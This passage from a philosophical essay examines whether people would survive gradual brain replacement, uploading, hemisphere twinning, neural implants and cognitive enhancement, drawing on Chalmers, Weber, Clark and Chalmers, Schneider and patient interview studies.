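If one of these models eventually gets every answer right, it will be very like the person in one respect, how they answer questionnaires. But the people in these studies were alive when they took part, and nobody thinks they moved into the model as its error fell. Similarly, a wife who can predict all her husband's answers hasn't become him. A model with a perfect score could also have a mind that works quite differently from the person's, or no mind at all.

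A person also does not have to match their own earlier answers to stay the same person. Someone who changes their mind between two rounds of a survey would match their first answers less closely than a perfect digital twin of their earlier self would, but they would still be the person who filled in both forms.

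## Replacing the brain part by part

Olson's case of the two uploads requires a file that technicians can run twice, and gradual replacement doesn't seem to need one. Devices take over from neurons one at a time, and at every moment there is one working brain and one candidate for being the patient. Kurzweil sometimes treats the procedure as safe for this reason. Chalmers calls it the safest form of uploading and is reasonably confident that people would survive it.

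Chalmers uses the same imagined operation to ask whether the patient would still be conscious and whether they would still be the same person. He starts with consciousness because he treats it as a condition of survival. If the operation left a machine that behaved like you but felt nothing, which philosophers call a zombie, then arguably you would no longer exist. Animalists reject this condition because they think a human animal can survive in a vegetative state, but few of them would want an operation that left them in one.

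### Would experience vanish or fade?

Some philosophers hold a biological theory of consciousness, on which only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He grants that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

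His argument assumes that engineers can build a perfect stand-in for a neuron, one that always gives the same output for the same input. They replace a patient's neurons one at a time. Since every stand-in sends the signals that the neuron would have sent, the patient behaves throughout as she would have without the operation, and goes on saying that she is conscious. Her experience could do one of three things:

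1. vanish suddenly when one part is replaced
2. fade over many replacements
3. continue throughout.

Chalmers argues against the possibility that experience would vanish suddenly when one crucial part of the brain is replaced. He suggests dividing that part into ten smaller parts and replacing them one at a time. Experience would then either fade over the ten replacements or vanish with one of them, in which case engineers could divide that part again. If they keep dividing, either experience fades at some stage or replacing a tiny piece of one neuron ends a full mental life. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that so small a change could have that effect.

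If experience fades, the patient must at some stage still be conscious but have lost much of her experience. She might see only in black and white, or see but no longer hear. She would still praise the red of the sunset, and plausibly still believe she sees it, because everything that shapes her judgements works as before. She would be conscious, rational and badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers thinks we could not take this possibility seriously if thousands of such people lived among us, so he concludes that experience would continue throughout the replacement.

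If Chalmers is right, any system organised like a conscious brain is conscious too. Although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer, and he thinks simulation can likewise reproduce consciousness.

His argument relies on plausibility, and he concedes that it is logically possible for the operation to turn everyone into zombies. He also predicts that partial replacement would convince most people that their friends were still conscious. He is probably right, but a friend who had become a zombie would convince them just as well.

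### Integrated information theory

Some scientists accept that experience would fade. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, uses a measure called phi for how far the parts of a system depend on the whole while keeping their own functions. According to the theory, a system needs high phi to have a rich consciousness. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, explains why this implies fading. High phi requires feedback between physical parts. A brain is full of feedback, whereas each transistor in an ordinary computer depends on only a few others, whatever program is running. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore hold that even a synapse-by-synapse simulation of a brain would experience nothing. According to the theory, as a computer takes over the work of the neurons, phi falls and the patient gradually becomes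 a zombie.

This conclusion depends on the hardware. Shanahan has to specify that the connections between neurons also move into the computer, since otherwise the physical feedback might remain. On this theory, artificial neurons wired together inside the skull might preserve consciousness, while a radio link to an ordinary computer would not.

Shanahan objects by imagining that somebody performs the operation on Tononi without telling him. "Twin Tononi" keeps defending the theory and insisting that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan of his own head, which shows that his living neurons are idle and a computer is doing their work. He can refuse to believe the scan, decide that he isn't conscious, or give up the theory. Shanahan expects him to give up the theory, because Tononi and Koch describe their own consciousness as the one thing they are absolutely certain of, and the twin's certainty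 has the same kind of causes as Tononi's.

Next, Shanahan supposes that a switch can wake the idle neurons. Somebody tortures the twin, erases the memory of the torture and switches Tononi's living brain back on. According to the theory, nobody suffered. Shanahan doubts that anyone who believes the theory would go through this for $10,000, however poor they were.

A refusal would not show that the theory is false, because someone 95% sure of it would still have good reason to turn down a 5% chance of torture. Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. When Tononi says he is conscious, he isn't relying on a measurement of his own phi, and a high value plays no part in producing the words. If the twin is wrong to trust his certainty that he is conscious, it isn't clear why Tononi is entitled to trust his own.

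### Whether anything can stand in for a neuron

Other critics reject the assumption that a perfect replacement is possible. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied to Chalmers in 2014, and John Danaher assessed the exchange for IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies. Pigliucci first argues that a model of photosynthesis makes no sugar, so a model of a brain may produce no consciousness. This argument is stronger against a standalone program than against an artificial neuron, which has to send real signals to living neurons.

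Pigliucci also argues that a device made from very different materials might not be able to do what neurons do, such as grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemicals. Whether silicon neurons would work as well is an unanswered empirical question. Danaher agrees with Pigliucci on this point. Engineers can build an artificial heart because everything a heart needs to do is visible from outside, but nobody knows which features of a neuron matter to consciousness.

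Engineers have made some progress in reproducing the electrical and chemical behaviour of neurons. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* describes devices that physically reproduce the electrochemical dynamics of brain cells instead of calculating them. The engineers built them to make computer chips smaller and more efficient, so they are not evidence that an artificial neuron could replace a living one in a brain.

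Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, argues that the laws of nature rule out truly equivalent replacements for parts of the brain, even if logic doesn't. Wang considers consciousness a mortal computation, meaning that it depends on particular hardware and ends when that hardware fails. On this view, a brain's settings result from one piece of tissue adapting to its own quirks, energy supply and decay, so engineers can't transfer them to other hardware. A silicon part might match a neuron's electrical signals for a while, but the neuron also depends on nearby blood vessels and glial cells to keep it stable.

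Wang adds that if the finished machine were conscious, its consciousness would belong to a new person. One could reply that living brains also change their material, so ordinary metabolism should produce new people too. Wang answers that a living brain maintains and repairs itself, whereas engineers rebuild the patient's brain from outside. The difference is real, but it is not obvious why it should determine who is having the experiences. A surgeon removing a tumour also changes a brain from outside. And if an installed artificial neuron could help the brain regulate itself, Wang's distinction would no longer separate artificial replacement from metabolism.

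Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject the replacement argument for the more radical reason that they believe experience is fundamental and a living, self-maintaining body is what an individual subject looks like from outside. On their view, the brain confines consciousness to one place but doesn't generate it, and each chip removes part of that confined consciousness. They suggest that the machine would go on talking, but patients might feel their thoughts becoming mechanical or foreign until there was nobody left to feel anything.

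Bekkers and Ciaunica take their evidence from artificial limbs. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user described wearing a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Bekkers and Ciaunica call this only a mild analogue, and it may be weaker than that, because an artificial arm doesn't do everything a living arm does, and its users can say that it feels strange. If Chalmers's patient told her doctor that her thoughts felt foreign, the chips would have changed her behaviour and so would not be perfect replacements. If she felt this but kept saying that all was well, she would be the deluded patient whose existence Chalmers finds unbelievable. Bekkers and Ciaunica have to accept that such patients are possible because of their metaphysics, rather than because of the evidence from prosthetics.

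### A hundred steps of 1%

Even if the patient stays conscious throughout, she might not be the same person at the end. Chalmers imagines technicians replacing 1% of Dave's brain every month. After one month the result is Dave1, after two months Dave2, and after 100 months Dave100, who has no living neurons left. He argues:

1. Each month's person is the same person as the previous month's.
2. If so, Dave100 is Dave.
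3. So Dave100 is Dave.

The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must hold that at least one month's work ends Dave's life. Chalmers then divides that month's work into smaller steps, since the technicians could replace the neurons involved, about 860 million or one per cent of a human brain, one at a time. Anyone who still insists that Dave dies along the way would have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. Since neurons die naturally, that view implies that we might all be dying without noticing.

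Chalmers also argues from the stream of consciousness. Suppose Dave is awake throughout the operation. Replacing one neuron doesn't interrupt his experience from one moment to the next, so replacing them all one by one doesn't either. There is then a single stream of consciousness, and a single stream belongs to one person.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) repeats Corabi and Schneider's objection that "continuous" is ambiguous here. The word might mean only that somebody is having experiences at every moment, in which case Dave could have the early experiences and a new person the later ones, with no gap between them. If it means that the same person has all the experiences, Chalmers has assumed what he needed to prove.

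If Dave survives an operation lasting years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive a faster one lasting hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the technicians replace the whole brain at once. Chalmers thinks this gives some support to the view that people survive destructive uploading. That view conflicts with his argument about BioDave and DigiDave.

Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship can keep its identity while sailors replace its planks over several years, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Similarly, Dave may need to pass through the half-replaced stages to survive the change from the old brain to the new one. Chalmers accepts this as a possible view, but he warns that questions about ships are partly about how we use words, while questions about survival seem deeper.

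### Heaps of sand and bricks of Lego

Chalmers admits that his hundred steps have the form of a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then after enough repetitions a single grain must count as a heap. A critic can therefore grant that each step looks harmless and still reject the conclusion.

The critic could hold that Dave's survival is indeterminate for part of the operation, so that in the fiftieth month, for example, there is no fact about whether he is still there. Or the critic could stop talking about identity and say that people survive, in a looser sense, to a degree. Each Dave would then largely survive as the next one, but the original Dave would hardly survive at all as Dave100, and the operation would kill him gradually. Chalmers finds both answers counterintuitive. He also asks why we should say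 that Dave is gradually dying rather than surviving throughout, since by the same reasoning the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would be gradually killing us too.

Dave's case also differs from the heap's because nobody knows in advance that Dave100 isn't Dave. We do know, without any argument, that one grain of sand isn't a heap, so any reasoning that concludes it is must contain a mistake. The comparison with heaps shows that a hundred plausible steps are not enough to prove that Dave100 is Dave, but it is no evidence that he isn't.

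Weir's main objection is that replacing the brain in a hundred steps isn't safe just because each step is small. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, because people survive fairly ordinary head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego.

Chalmers would reply that his circuits perform the functions of the missing neurons, while Lego performs none of them. Weir answers that this difference matters only if preserving those functions preserves the person, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

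Weir is right that the argument depends on function, but this doesn't show that the operation kills anybody. The Lego case is also importantly different, because a patient with enough Lego in his head stops thinking, whereas with perfect circuits neither a doctor nor the patient could detect anything wrong at any stage. Still, someone who doubts that function is what matters can agree that the first month is safe and have no reason to accept that the ninetieth is. The hundred-step argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already find a psychological theory attractive.

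### Wiley and Koene on speed and distance

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan would accept gradual replacement. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that this preference is inconsistent. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, identical down to the last atom. They then introduce an intermediate case, instant replacement, in which tiny devices learn what each neuron does and then all take over at once.

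The first half of Wiley and Koene's argument compares instant replacement with scan-and-copy. Both involve a change of location. Scanning puts the new brain somewhere else, and replacement puts each device about 10 to 100 microns from its neuron, because the two can't occupy the same place. Over 86 billion neurons, these distances total 860 to 8,600 kilometres. They ask why a few metres across an operating theatre should matter if microns don't. Anyone who thinks distance matters must either name a distance at which the patient suddenly dies or say that two identical brains contain different proportions of the original person because one is further away.

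The second half compares instant with slow replacement and applies the same reasoning to speed. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing 86 billion neurons would take 86 million seconds, or about 1,000 days. At 10,000 a second it would take about 100 days, and at a million a second about 24 hours. Wiley and Koene see no speed at which survival could plausibly turn into death, and they don't think a gradual change from one to the other makes sense either. They conclude that the simplest view is that speed doesn't affect survival.

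If both halves of the argument work, people survive both slow replacement and scan-and-copy, or they survive neither. Wiley and Koene believe that people survive both, but a pessimist could use the same argument to conclude that people survive neither. Wiley and Koene deny that theirs is a heap argument, because the dispute is about whether the two ends of the series differ.

They also point out that gradual replacement could leave the original brain unharmed, as in Shanahan's story about Tononi. If the living neurons are only idle, somebody could reactivate them while the computer kept running, and there would be two candidates for being the original person, as with BioDave and DigiDave. Somebody could also copy a gradual upload once it is running as software, so replacing neurons slowly can't prevent branching after the operation, even if it avoids branching during it.

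### Weber's reply from immanent causation

Weber defends the preference for gradual replacement in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025). He starts from the principle Olson used against uploading, that a material thing can change all its matter slowly but not all at once. If a garage scrapped every part of a car overnight and built the same model from new parts, the owner would have a new car. Wiley and Koene's principle would imply that the owner still has the old car.

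Weber explains this with immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later states. Your table exists today, with a scratch on it, because it existed yesterday with that scratch. If one of Michelangelo's statues had crumbled to dust, putting every particle back in place would produce a replica, because the statue itself would not have caused the new arrangement.

To apply this to replacement, Weber distinguishes an object's old parts from its new ones. A new part becomes old after working alongside the others for a while. The more an object's next state depends on old parts, the more immanent causation there is. He imagines an object with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become old. If one part changes in each unit of time, three parts are new at any moment and 97 are old. If five change, 85 are old, and if ten change, 70 are. If all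 100 change at once, none are old.

The same calculation works for a brain. Nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become an established part, so the figure of one day in this table is invented.

| Neurons replaced per second | Time to replace the whole brain | Largest share of new parts at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,000 days | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | About 100 days | 1% |
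| 100,000 | About 10 days | 10% |
| 1 million | About 24 hours | Almost 100% |
| All at once | No time | 100% |

Weber then argues that slow replacement leaves one continuing piece of mental hardware, which begins as living tissue and ends as silicon. Instant replacement and scan-and-copy both destroy one brain and put another in its place. If survival requires the same hardware to continue, only slow replacement meets the requirement.

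Weber's reply to Wiley and Koene succeeds. They rely heavily on the fact that every procedure ends with the same object, but an object's history can affect which object it is. Weber notes that an exact duplicate of your future self with no causal connection to you would not even be a candidate for being you. The difference he finds between slow and instant replacement is also not specific to uploading, so he can't be accused of inventing it to defend a prejudice.

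Weber's argument is less complete as a case that you would survive slow replacement. In his formal argument, he treats the continuity of mental hardware as necessary for survival, but meeting one necessary condition doesn't guarantee that you survive. He needs the stronger claim that you survive whenever your brain continues and supports your mental life. He says this claim holds on a popular kind of psychological theory and on some biological theories, but not on others.

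The argument also depends on how long new parts take to become established. A perfect artificial neuron does its whole job from the first moment. If that is enough to make it an established part, there is no waiting period, and replacing a brain in a day is as safe as taking three years. Weber would still object to instant replacement, since it leaves no established parts for the new ones to join. That leaves only a rule against replacing too much at once, and nobody can say where the limit is.

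Weber accepts that there will be either a sharp limit that nobody can find or a range of cases in which survival is indeterminate. The second option conflicts with the common belief, which Parfit rejected, that survival must be all or nothing. Weber suggests that people believe this, whether or not it is true, because they imagine such cases from the inside and nobody can imagine half having an experience.

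### Joining a living hemisphere to an artificial one

Replacing neurons one at a time may never be practical. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, describes the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe's proposal to work with whole hemispheres instead. Surgeons already cut the connections between the hemispheres to treat some severe epilepsy, and patients can recover without major changes in memory or personality. After the more extensive operations, each hemisphere seems to have a separate consciousness. Watanabe infers that the connections normally merge the two consciousnesses, and that an artificial connection might merge the consciousness of a living hemisphere with that of an artificial one.

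The procedure would have four stages:

1. Surgeons separate the patient's hemispheres and put electrodes where the connections were.
2. They link each living hemisphere to an empty artificial one.
3. The patient's consciousness spreads into the artificial hemispheres.
4. Engineers disconnect the artificial hemispheres from the living ones and join them to each other.

Moravec's version is similar, except that his computer sits between the hemispheres and takes over as they fail. Both proposals aim to keep the patient conscious throughout, which a scan after death can't do. Watanabe, quoted by Weir, writes that if we woke in a machine with all our memories, "we would not pause and wonder who we are". That is probably true, but a copy that was mistaken about its identity wouldn't wonder either.

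Watanabe's procedure also loses the main advantage of gradual replacement, because it leaves more than one candidate for being the original person. After the last stage there are three conscious beings, one in each living hemisphere and one in the machine. If surgeons reconnect the living hemispheres, there are two. The Uehiro article compares this to an embryo that splits into identical twins, neither of whom is the same individual as the original embryo.

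The order of the stages could change the result. Suppose the living hemispheres died while they were still linked to the artificial ones. Each patient would then have lost half of a working whole, much as people do when surgeons remove a hemisphere. If Weber is right, the result would depend on whether the artificial half had become an established part by then. But the surgeons would still have to avoid leaving two linked pairs that could each be considered the patient.

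### What each theory implies

The table covers cases in which the patient stays conscious and there is never a second candidate for being that patient. With only one candidate, the clause against branching and Cerullo's branching identity make no difference.

| Theory | Slow replacement inside a living body | Instant replacement inside a living body | Slow replacement, after which the body dies |
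|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological theory that allows any reliable cause | You survive | You survive | You survive |
| Psychological theory that requires the same hardware | You survive, if artificial parts can join the brain | You die | You survive, if the hardware keeps running |
| Pattern view | You survive | You survive | You survive |
| Closest-continuer theory | You survive, if the result is close enough | You survive, if the result is close enough | You survive, if the result is close enough |
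| Brain view that requires living tissue | You die at some stage | You die | You die at some stage |
| Brain view that allows artificial parts | You survive | You die | You survive, if the hardware keeps running |
| Animalism | You survive, if the body stays alive | You survive, if the body stays alive | You die with the body |
| Further-fact view | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| No-self view | Nobody survives | Nobody survives | Nobody survives |

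Weber notes that, according to animalism, a human animal could survive losing its biological brain as long as the rest of it stayed alive, so the speed of the replacement would hardly matter. The lower brain is the difficult part because it controls breathing and other vital functions. If a device took these over, an animalist would have to decide whether the organism was living with the help of a machine, like a patient with a pacemaker, or had died and left a body that a machine kept working.

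It is harder for animalists to accept that a person survives replacement of the whole body. Living things take in new matter by metabolising it, and a silicon part doesn't become living tissue however long it stays in place. If inorganic parts replace every cell, no organism seems to remain, even if Weber is right that one material object lasted throughout.

An animalist who thinks you survive with an artificial brain must also explain who thinks your thoughts. If the device has become part of the animal, the animal thinks with it. If the device is only equipment inside the skull, you might still be alive but no longer thinking, and the thoughts that seem to be yours would belong to the device.

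## Adding implants and AI systems to a living brain

Augmentation looks like the safest of the proposals, because surgeons add a device and leave the brain where it is. Nobody has to travel as data, and no rival patient wakes up in the next room. But discussions of merging with AI often run together three questions:

1. Is the device part of you?
2. If it changes you greatly, are you still there?
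3. If your biological part dies, does the rest carry you on?

Whether a device is part of a person, whether the person could survive as that device alone, and whether the person's character has changed are separate questions, and their answers can differ. An artificial hip may well be part of the woman who walks on it, but nobody thinks she would survive if only the hip remained. A stroke can change a man's character completely without adding anything to him.

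### What implants do in people now

On January 28, 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, which roughly 26 people now use. In *The Merge*, a story in *LIFE* magazine, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how a robot sewed fine threads lined with electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh used to work his computer with a stick in his mouth. Now he moves the cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go.

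A computer uses signals from Arbaugh's implant to work out which movement he intends. The implant does none of his remembering or deciding, so Vance overstates its role in writing that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

Older kinds of implant have reached far more people. *Celebrating the One Millionth Cochlear Implant* (Zeng, 2022) marks the millionth implant of a device that turns sound into signals for the hearing nerve. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Lozano et al., 2019) reports that more than 160,000 people had received electrodes deep in the brain, mostly for movement disorders. The most impressive recent results come from single patients. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man who had almost lost his speech to motor neurone disease. A computer used recordings from 256 electrodes in his brain to turn his attempts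 to speak into text, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 97.5% accuracy.

Devices that help with memory are at an earlier stage. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes work at the University of Southern California on an artificial hippocampus, which would help people with severe memory loss form new memories. Such a device would bear more directly on questions of identity, because many theories of identity focus on memory.

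### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a device can be part of someone's mind without being implanted. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape 90 degrees in your head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. If a player had an implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does, most of us would call the implant's work part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why we should treat the button differently, when the only obvious difference is that it is outside her skull.

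Clark and Chalmers then move from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. On their view, if he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief even though his brain was exactly the same.

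One objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, while Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers argue that the robot in the film *The Terminator* is still remembering, in an odd way, when it sees the information it recalls displayed in front of its eyes. Another objection is that someone could steal the notebook, but they point out that drink or a surgeon could interfere with Inga's memory too.

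Not every handy source of information qualifies. Otto's notebook has four features that make the case convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last feature, past acceptance, is necessary, but it matters for AI systems. If an assistant connected to your brain reminds you of an address you once learned, it resembles the notebook. If it gives you the boiling point of caesium, which you never knew, it has every feature except past acceptance. It is then hard to say whether you already believed this or have just learned it from the assistant. Requiring past acceptance is more sensible, since otherwise anyone with a good enough connection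 would already believe most of what is in an encyclopedia.

### Does an extended mind mean an extended person?

Clark and Chalmers also say that Otto himself extends into his surroundings and is a combination of an organism and a notebook. They reason that most of what makes a person who they are, including nearly all their beliefs, is not conscious at any given moment. If only conscious states counted, the self would shrink to whatever is passing through a person's mind now and lose its continuity over time.

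Olson replies in *The Extended Self* that even if some of Otto's beliefs are partly in the notebook, Otto himself extends into it only if thinking beings are literally bundles of mental states. On that view, which resembles Hume's, beliefs are parts of the believer, so if a belief is partly in the notebook, Otto is too. On other views, a belief is something Otto has, and it needn't be inside him. Similarly, a shopkeeper's debts may be recorded on a bank's computer in another city, but she doesn't extend to that city.

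In *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, Harris (2020) argues that if we are organisms or brains, we never extend into notebooks, because no human organism or brain has a notebook as a part. He leaves open that we might instead be bundles of mental states, or things that an organism and its equipment could together make up. But he argues that no plausible theory of how people last through time supports the claim that Otto has grown to include his notebook.

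Another possibility, which Harris takes from the philosopher Kengo Miyazono, is that the beliefs in the notebook belong to a larger thinker made up of Otto and the notebook. Otto would then be only part of that thinker. Saying instead that Otto is the larger thinker would bring back Olson's problem of two thinkers in one chair, because the organism that carries the notebook has a working brain and presumably also thinks.

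The philosopher Brie Gertler rejects the extended self for a different reason. She holds that the self, in the sense that matters for telling one person from another, consists of states that a person can know in a way nobody else can. On her view, the contents of a notebook do not qualify, because other people can read them in the same way. An implant would fit her requirement better if it put information straight into the wearer's awareness, but she would still have to decide whether the wearer had this special knowledge of everything stored in the device or only of what it delivered.

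Olson seems right that the step from an extended mind to an extended person needs an extra premise. But for someone who already accepts a bundle view, the idea of an extended person has an alarming consequence. Suppose that 60% of Otto's direct psychological links to yesterday run through the notebook. A thief who burned it would leave only 40%, which is below the half that Parfit required for strong connectedness. On a psychological theory, the thief might have ended Otto's life without touching him. Clark and Chalmers come close to accepting this when they suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

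Turner and Schneider draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same kind of case. If we survive through psychological continuity, a device that recovers lost memories could help an Alzheimer's patient survive. They are less sure about narrative theories, which also require a person to have a story that ties her life together. A wearable camera can take pictures all day, and software can arrange them into a story. This can be interpreted as giving the wearer a better story than she could have put together herself, or as giving her only a biography she did not write.

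### What patients say about themselves

Several research teams have asked people with implants whether they still feel like themselves. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (Schüpbach et al., 2006) reports interviews with 29 patients before they received deep brain stimulation and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients could move much better, but 19 of them described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves. *Becoming More Oneself?* (De Haan et al., 2017) reports interviews with 18 people who had the same treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt more like themselves than before, which makes sense if you regard a compulsion as separate from the person who has it.

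The strongest attachment to a device appeared in a Melbourne trial. *Prediction of Seizure Likelihood* (Cook et al., 2013) describes 15 people with epilepsy that drugs had failed to control. Electrodes recorded activity from the surface of the brain, and a handheld unit showed a coloured light for high, moderate or low seizure risk. The predictions were good enough for ten patients to start using the warnings. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert et al., 2019) reports long interviews with six of the participants. Some had gained confidence and a feeling of control, but the device had caused others serious distress.

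One of the women who benefited came to feel that she and the device had become one. The company behind it ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it. In *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer* (2023), Gilbert, Ienca and Cook describe her grief at losing what felt like part of herself.

Her device met some of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. It was always with her, she could consult it at a glance, and she trusted it. But its warnings gave her information she had never had before, so it worked more like an extra sense than like Otto's memory. If it was part of her mind, it was a part like an eye, which a person can lose without becoming someone else.

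These interviews are valuable evidence about how patients feel, though the samples are small and none of the studies can separate the effects of the device from those of the illness, the drugs and the relief of getting better. They are much weaker evidence about numerical identity. A patient who complains that she doesn't feel like herself is describing a change in her qualities, as relatives do when they call a stroke patient a different person. Feeling entirely like yourself doesn't prove that you are the same person either, since a perfect copy would feel that way too.

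The reports do bear indirectly on theories that tie identity to psychology. If a patient had lost most of her memories, intentions and character overnight, those theories would give us reason to think that someone new had replaced her. Nothing like that happened in these studies. The patients remembered their lives before the operation well enough to miss them. The woman in Melbourne survived both the implantation and the removal, so whatever the device was to her, she didn't need it to exist.

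### One enhancement after another

In *Future Minds*, Schneider (2008) imagines someone who, in 2025, adds an internet connection to her retina and then extra circuits for her working memory. By 2060, many small enhancements have made her "posthuman", with abilities so far beyond ours that she is no longer clearly human. By 2600, she differs from a superintelligent AI only in where she came from. Schneider asks whether the woman has lost any essential property, one that she can't exist without. If she has, the sharper mind belongs to somebody else, and the enhancements have killed her. Schneider also asks "At what point will you even be you?" in *The Future of the Mind*, a short piece for Edge.

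The worry about adding devices to a living brain combines two dangers. The first is that the devices replace too much of the brain, which is the same danger as in gradual replacement. Schneider, speaking to Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, calls this "brain drain". The second is that the person's psychology changes too much, which could happen even if every neuron stayed in place. On the brain view, the person should fear losing brain tissue, while on a psychological theory they should fear losing their memories and character.

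Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who accepts moderate enhancement but opposes the radical kind, is concerned with psychology. His book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) includes a chapter on the threat to identity. By radical enhancement he means improvement far beyond what is currently possible for human beings. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014) sets out the beginning of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

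1. Your memories of your own life are crucial to your identity.
2. Remembering is not like playing back a recording. You rebuild the past each time with the mental resources you have now.
3. After radical enhancement, your old life would seem dull and unimportant, so you would have little reason to rebuild it.
4. Your links to the person you were would therefore fade.

A man who can hold a thousand equations in his head may find it hard to care about the afternoon he finally understood long division, but he wouldn't necessarily forget it. Many adults enjoy remembering what they did at seven, even though they find most of it unimpressive. Better mental abilities might also make the past easier to reconstruct. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies (2016) also finds reasons to doubt Agar's predictions about how severe the effects of radical enhancement would be. Davies is addressing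 Agar's claim that enhancement would cut people off from what they now value, but the argument about memory depends on the same kind of prediction.

*Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* quotes another of Danaher's objections to Agar, that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid death and would then be worth the risk. The objection works only if the loss of identity is uncertain. Someone sure that the enhanced person would be somebody else would not expect to live longer by agreeing, but someone who saw a one-in-three chance of surviving would have a reason to try. Schneider told Horgan that she might take such a gamble and accept some brain chips if a tumour were going to kill her within a month.

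Several philosophers would answer more confidently than Schneider does. Chalmers thinks it is reasonable to hold that he would survive if engineers overhauled his mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity from each stage to the next, even if he ended up with a completely different mental architecture. An animalist would say that the woman of 2060 is the same person because she is the same living animal, however much her intelligence has been enhanced. Anyone who follows Clark and Chalmers can say that people have always added to their minds, with language, writing and slide rules, and that a module plugged into the brain would contribute to its thinking as if it had always been there.

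The comparison with slide rules shows that adding something needn't end a life. It is less helpful for changes as large as the ones Schneider describes, because using a slide rule doesn't change a person's aims and character. Chalmers's answer deals with large changes directly, and simple arithmetic shows what it relies on.

### How connections fade

Suppose that someone receives a series of enhancements, and that each year a hypothetical 90% of her remaining direct psychological connections to any given time survive. After *n* years, the share that remains is 0.9ⁿ.

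| Years since the first enhancement | Direct connections that remain | Strongly connected to the start? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes |
| 6 | 53% | Yes |
| 7 | 48% | No |
| 20 | 12% | No |

By the seventh year she is no longer strongly connected to the woman who had the first operation. But each year's link to the next is still 90%, so the chain of strong connections is unbroken, and on a theory that requires only psychological continuity she has survived all twenty years. This is why Chalmers can allow such a large total change.

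Suppose that a clinic makes seven years' worth of changes in one night, and the patient wakes up with 48% of her connections to the day before. She has changed as much as the woman who took seven years, but the whole loss occurs in a single link. By Parfit's measure that link is too weak, so the chain has broken and the patient no longer exists. A psychological theorist therefore has a reason to care about the speed of change, just as Weber does about how fast engineers replace a brain's hardware.

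The clinic could try to avoid this problem by making the changes one at a time through the night and waking the patient for a minute after each. Each waking stage would then be strongly connected to the one before, completing the chain by morning. But it is hard to believe that the patient's survival could depend on being woken a few times. A theorist could require each stage to last long enough for the patient to act on her old intentions and get used to the new memories, but nobody has a principled way to say how long that is.

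Psychological theories also differ in the kind of continuity they require. Sauchelli notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that some require a minimum share of the normal connections between one day and the next, while others require the mental states to form a structure, such as a life story or a set of commitments. A woman who kept 90% of her connections every year could fail the structural requirement if the 10% she lost always came from the projects that gave her life its structure.

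People without implants also lose most of their connections to their childhood, so anyone who says that slow enhancement kills has to explain why growing up doesn't. Schneider could reply that growing up follows a course that human minds are made for. But that is a biological standard, which fits better with animalism, and animalism implies that the enhanced woman survives anyway.

### Fusing with something much larger

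So far the devices have added abilities to one mind. An AI system might also have aims and something like a character of its own. Joining it to a person would then be more like combining two people than like giving one person a new sense.

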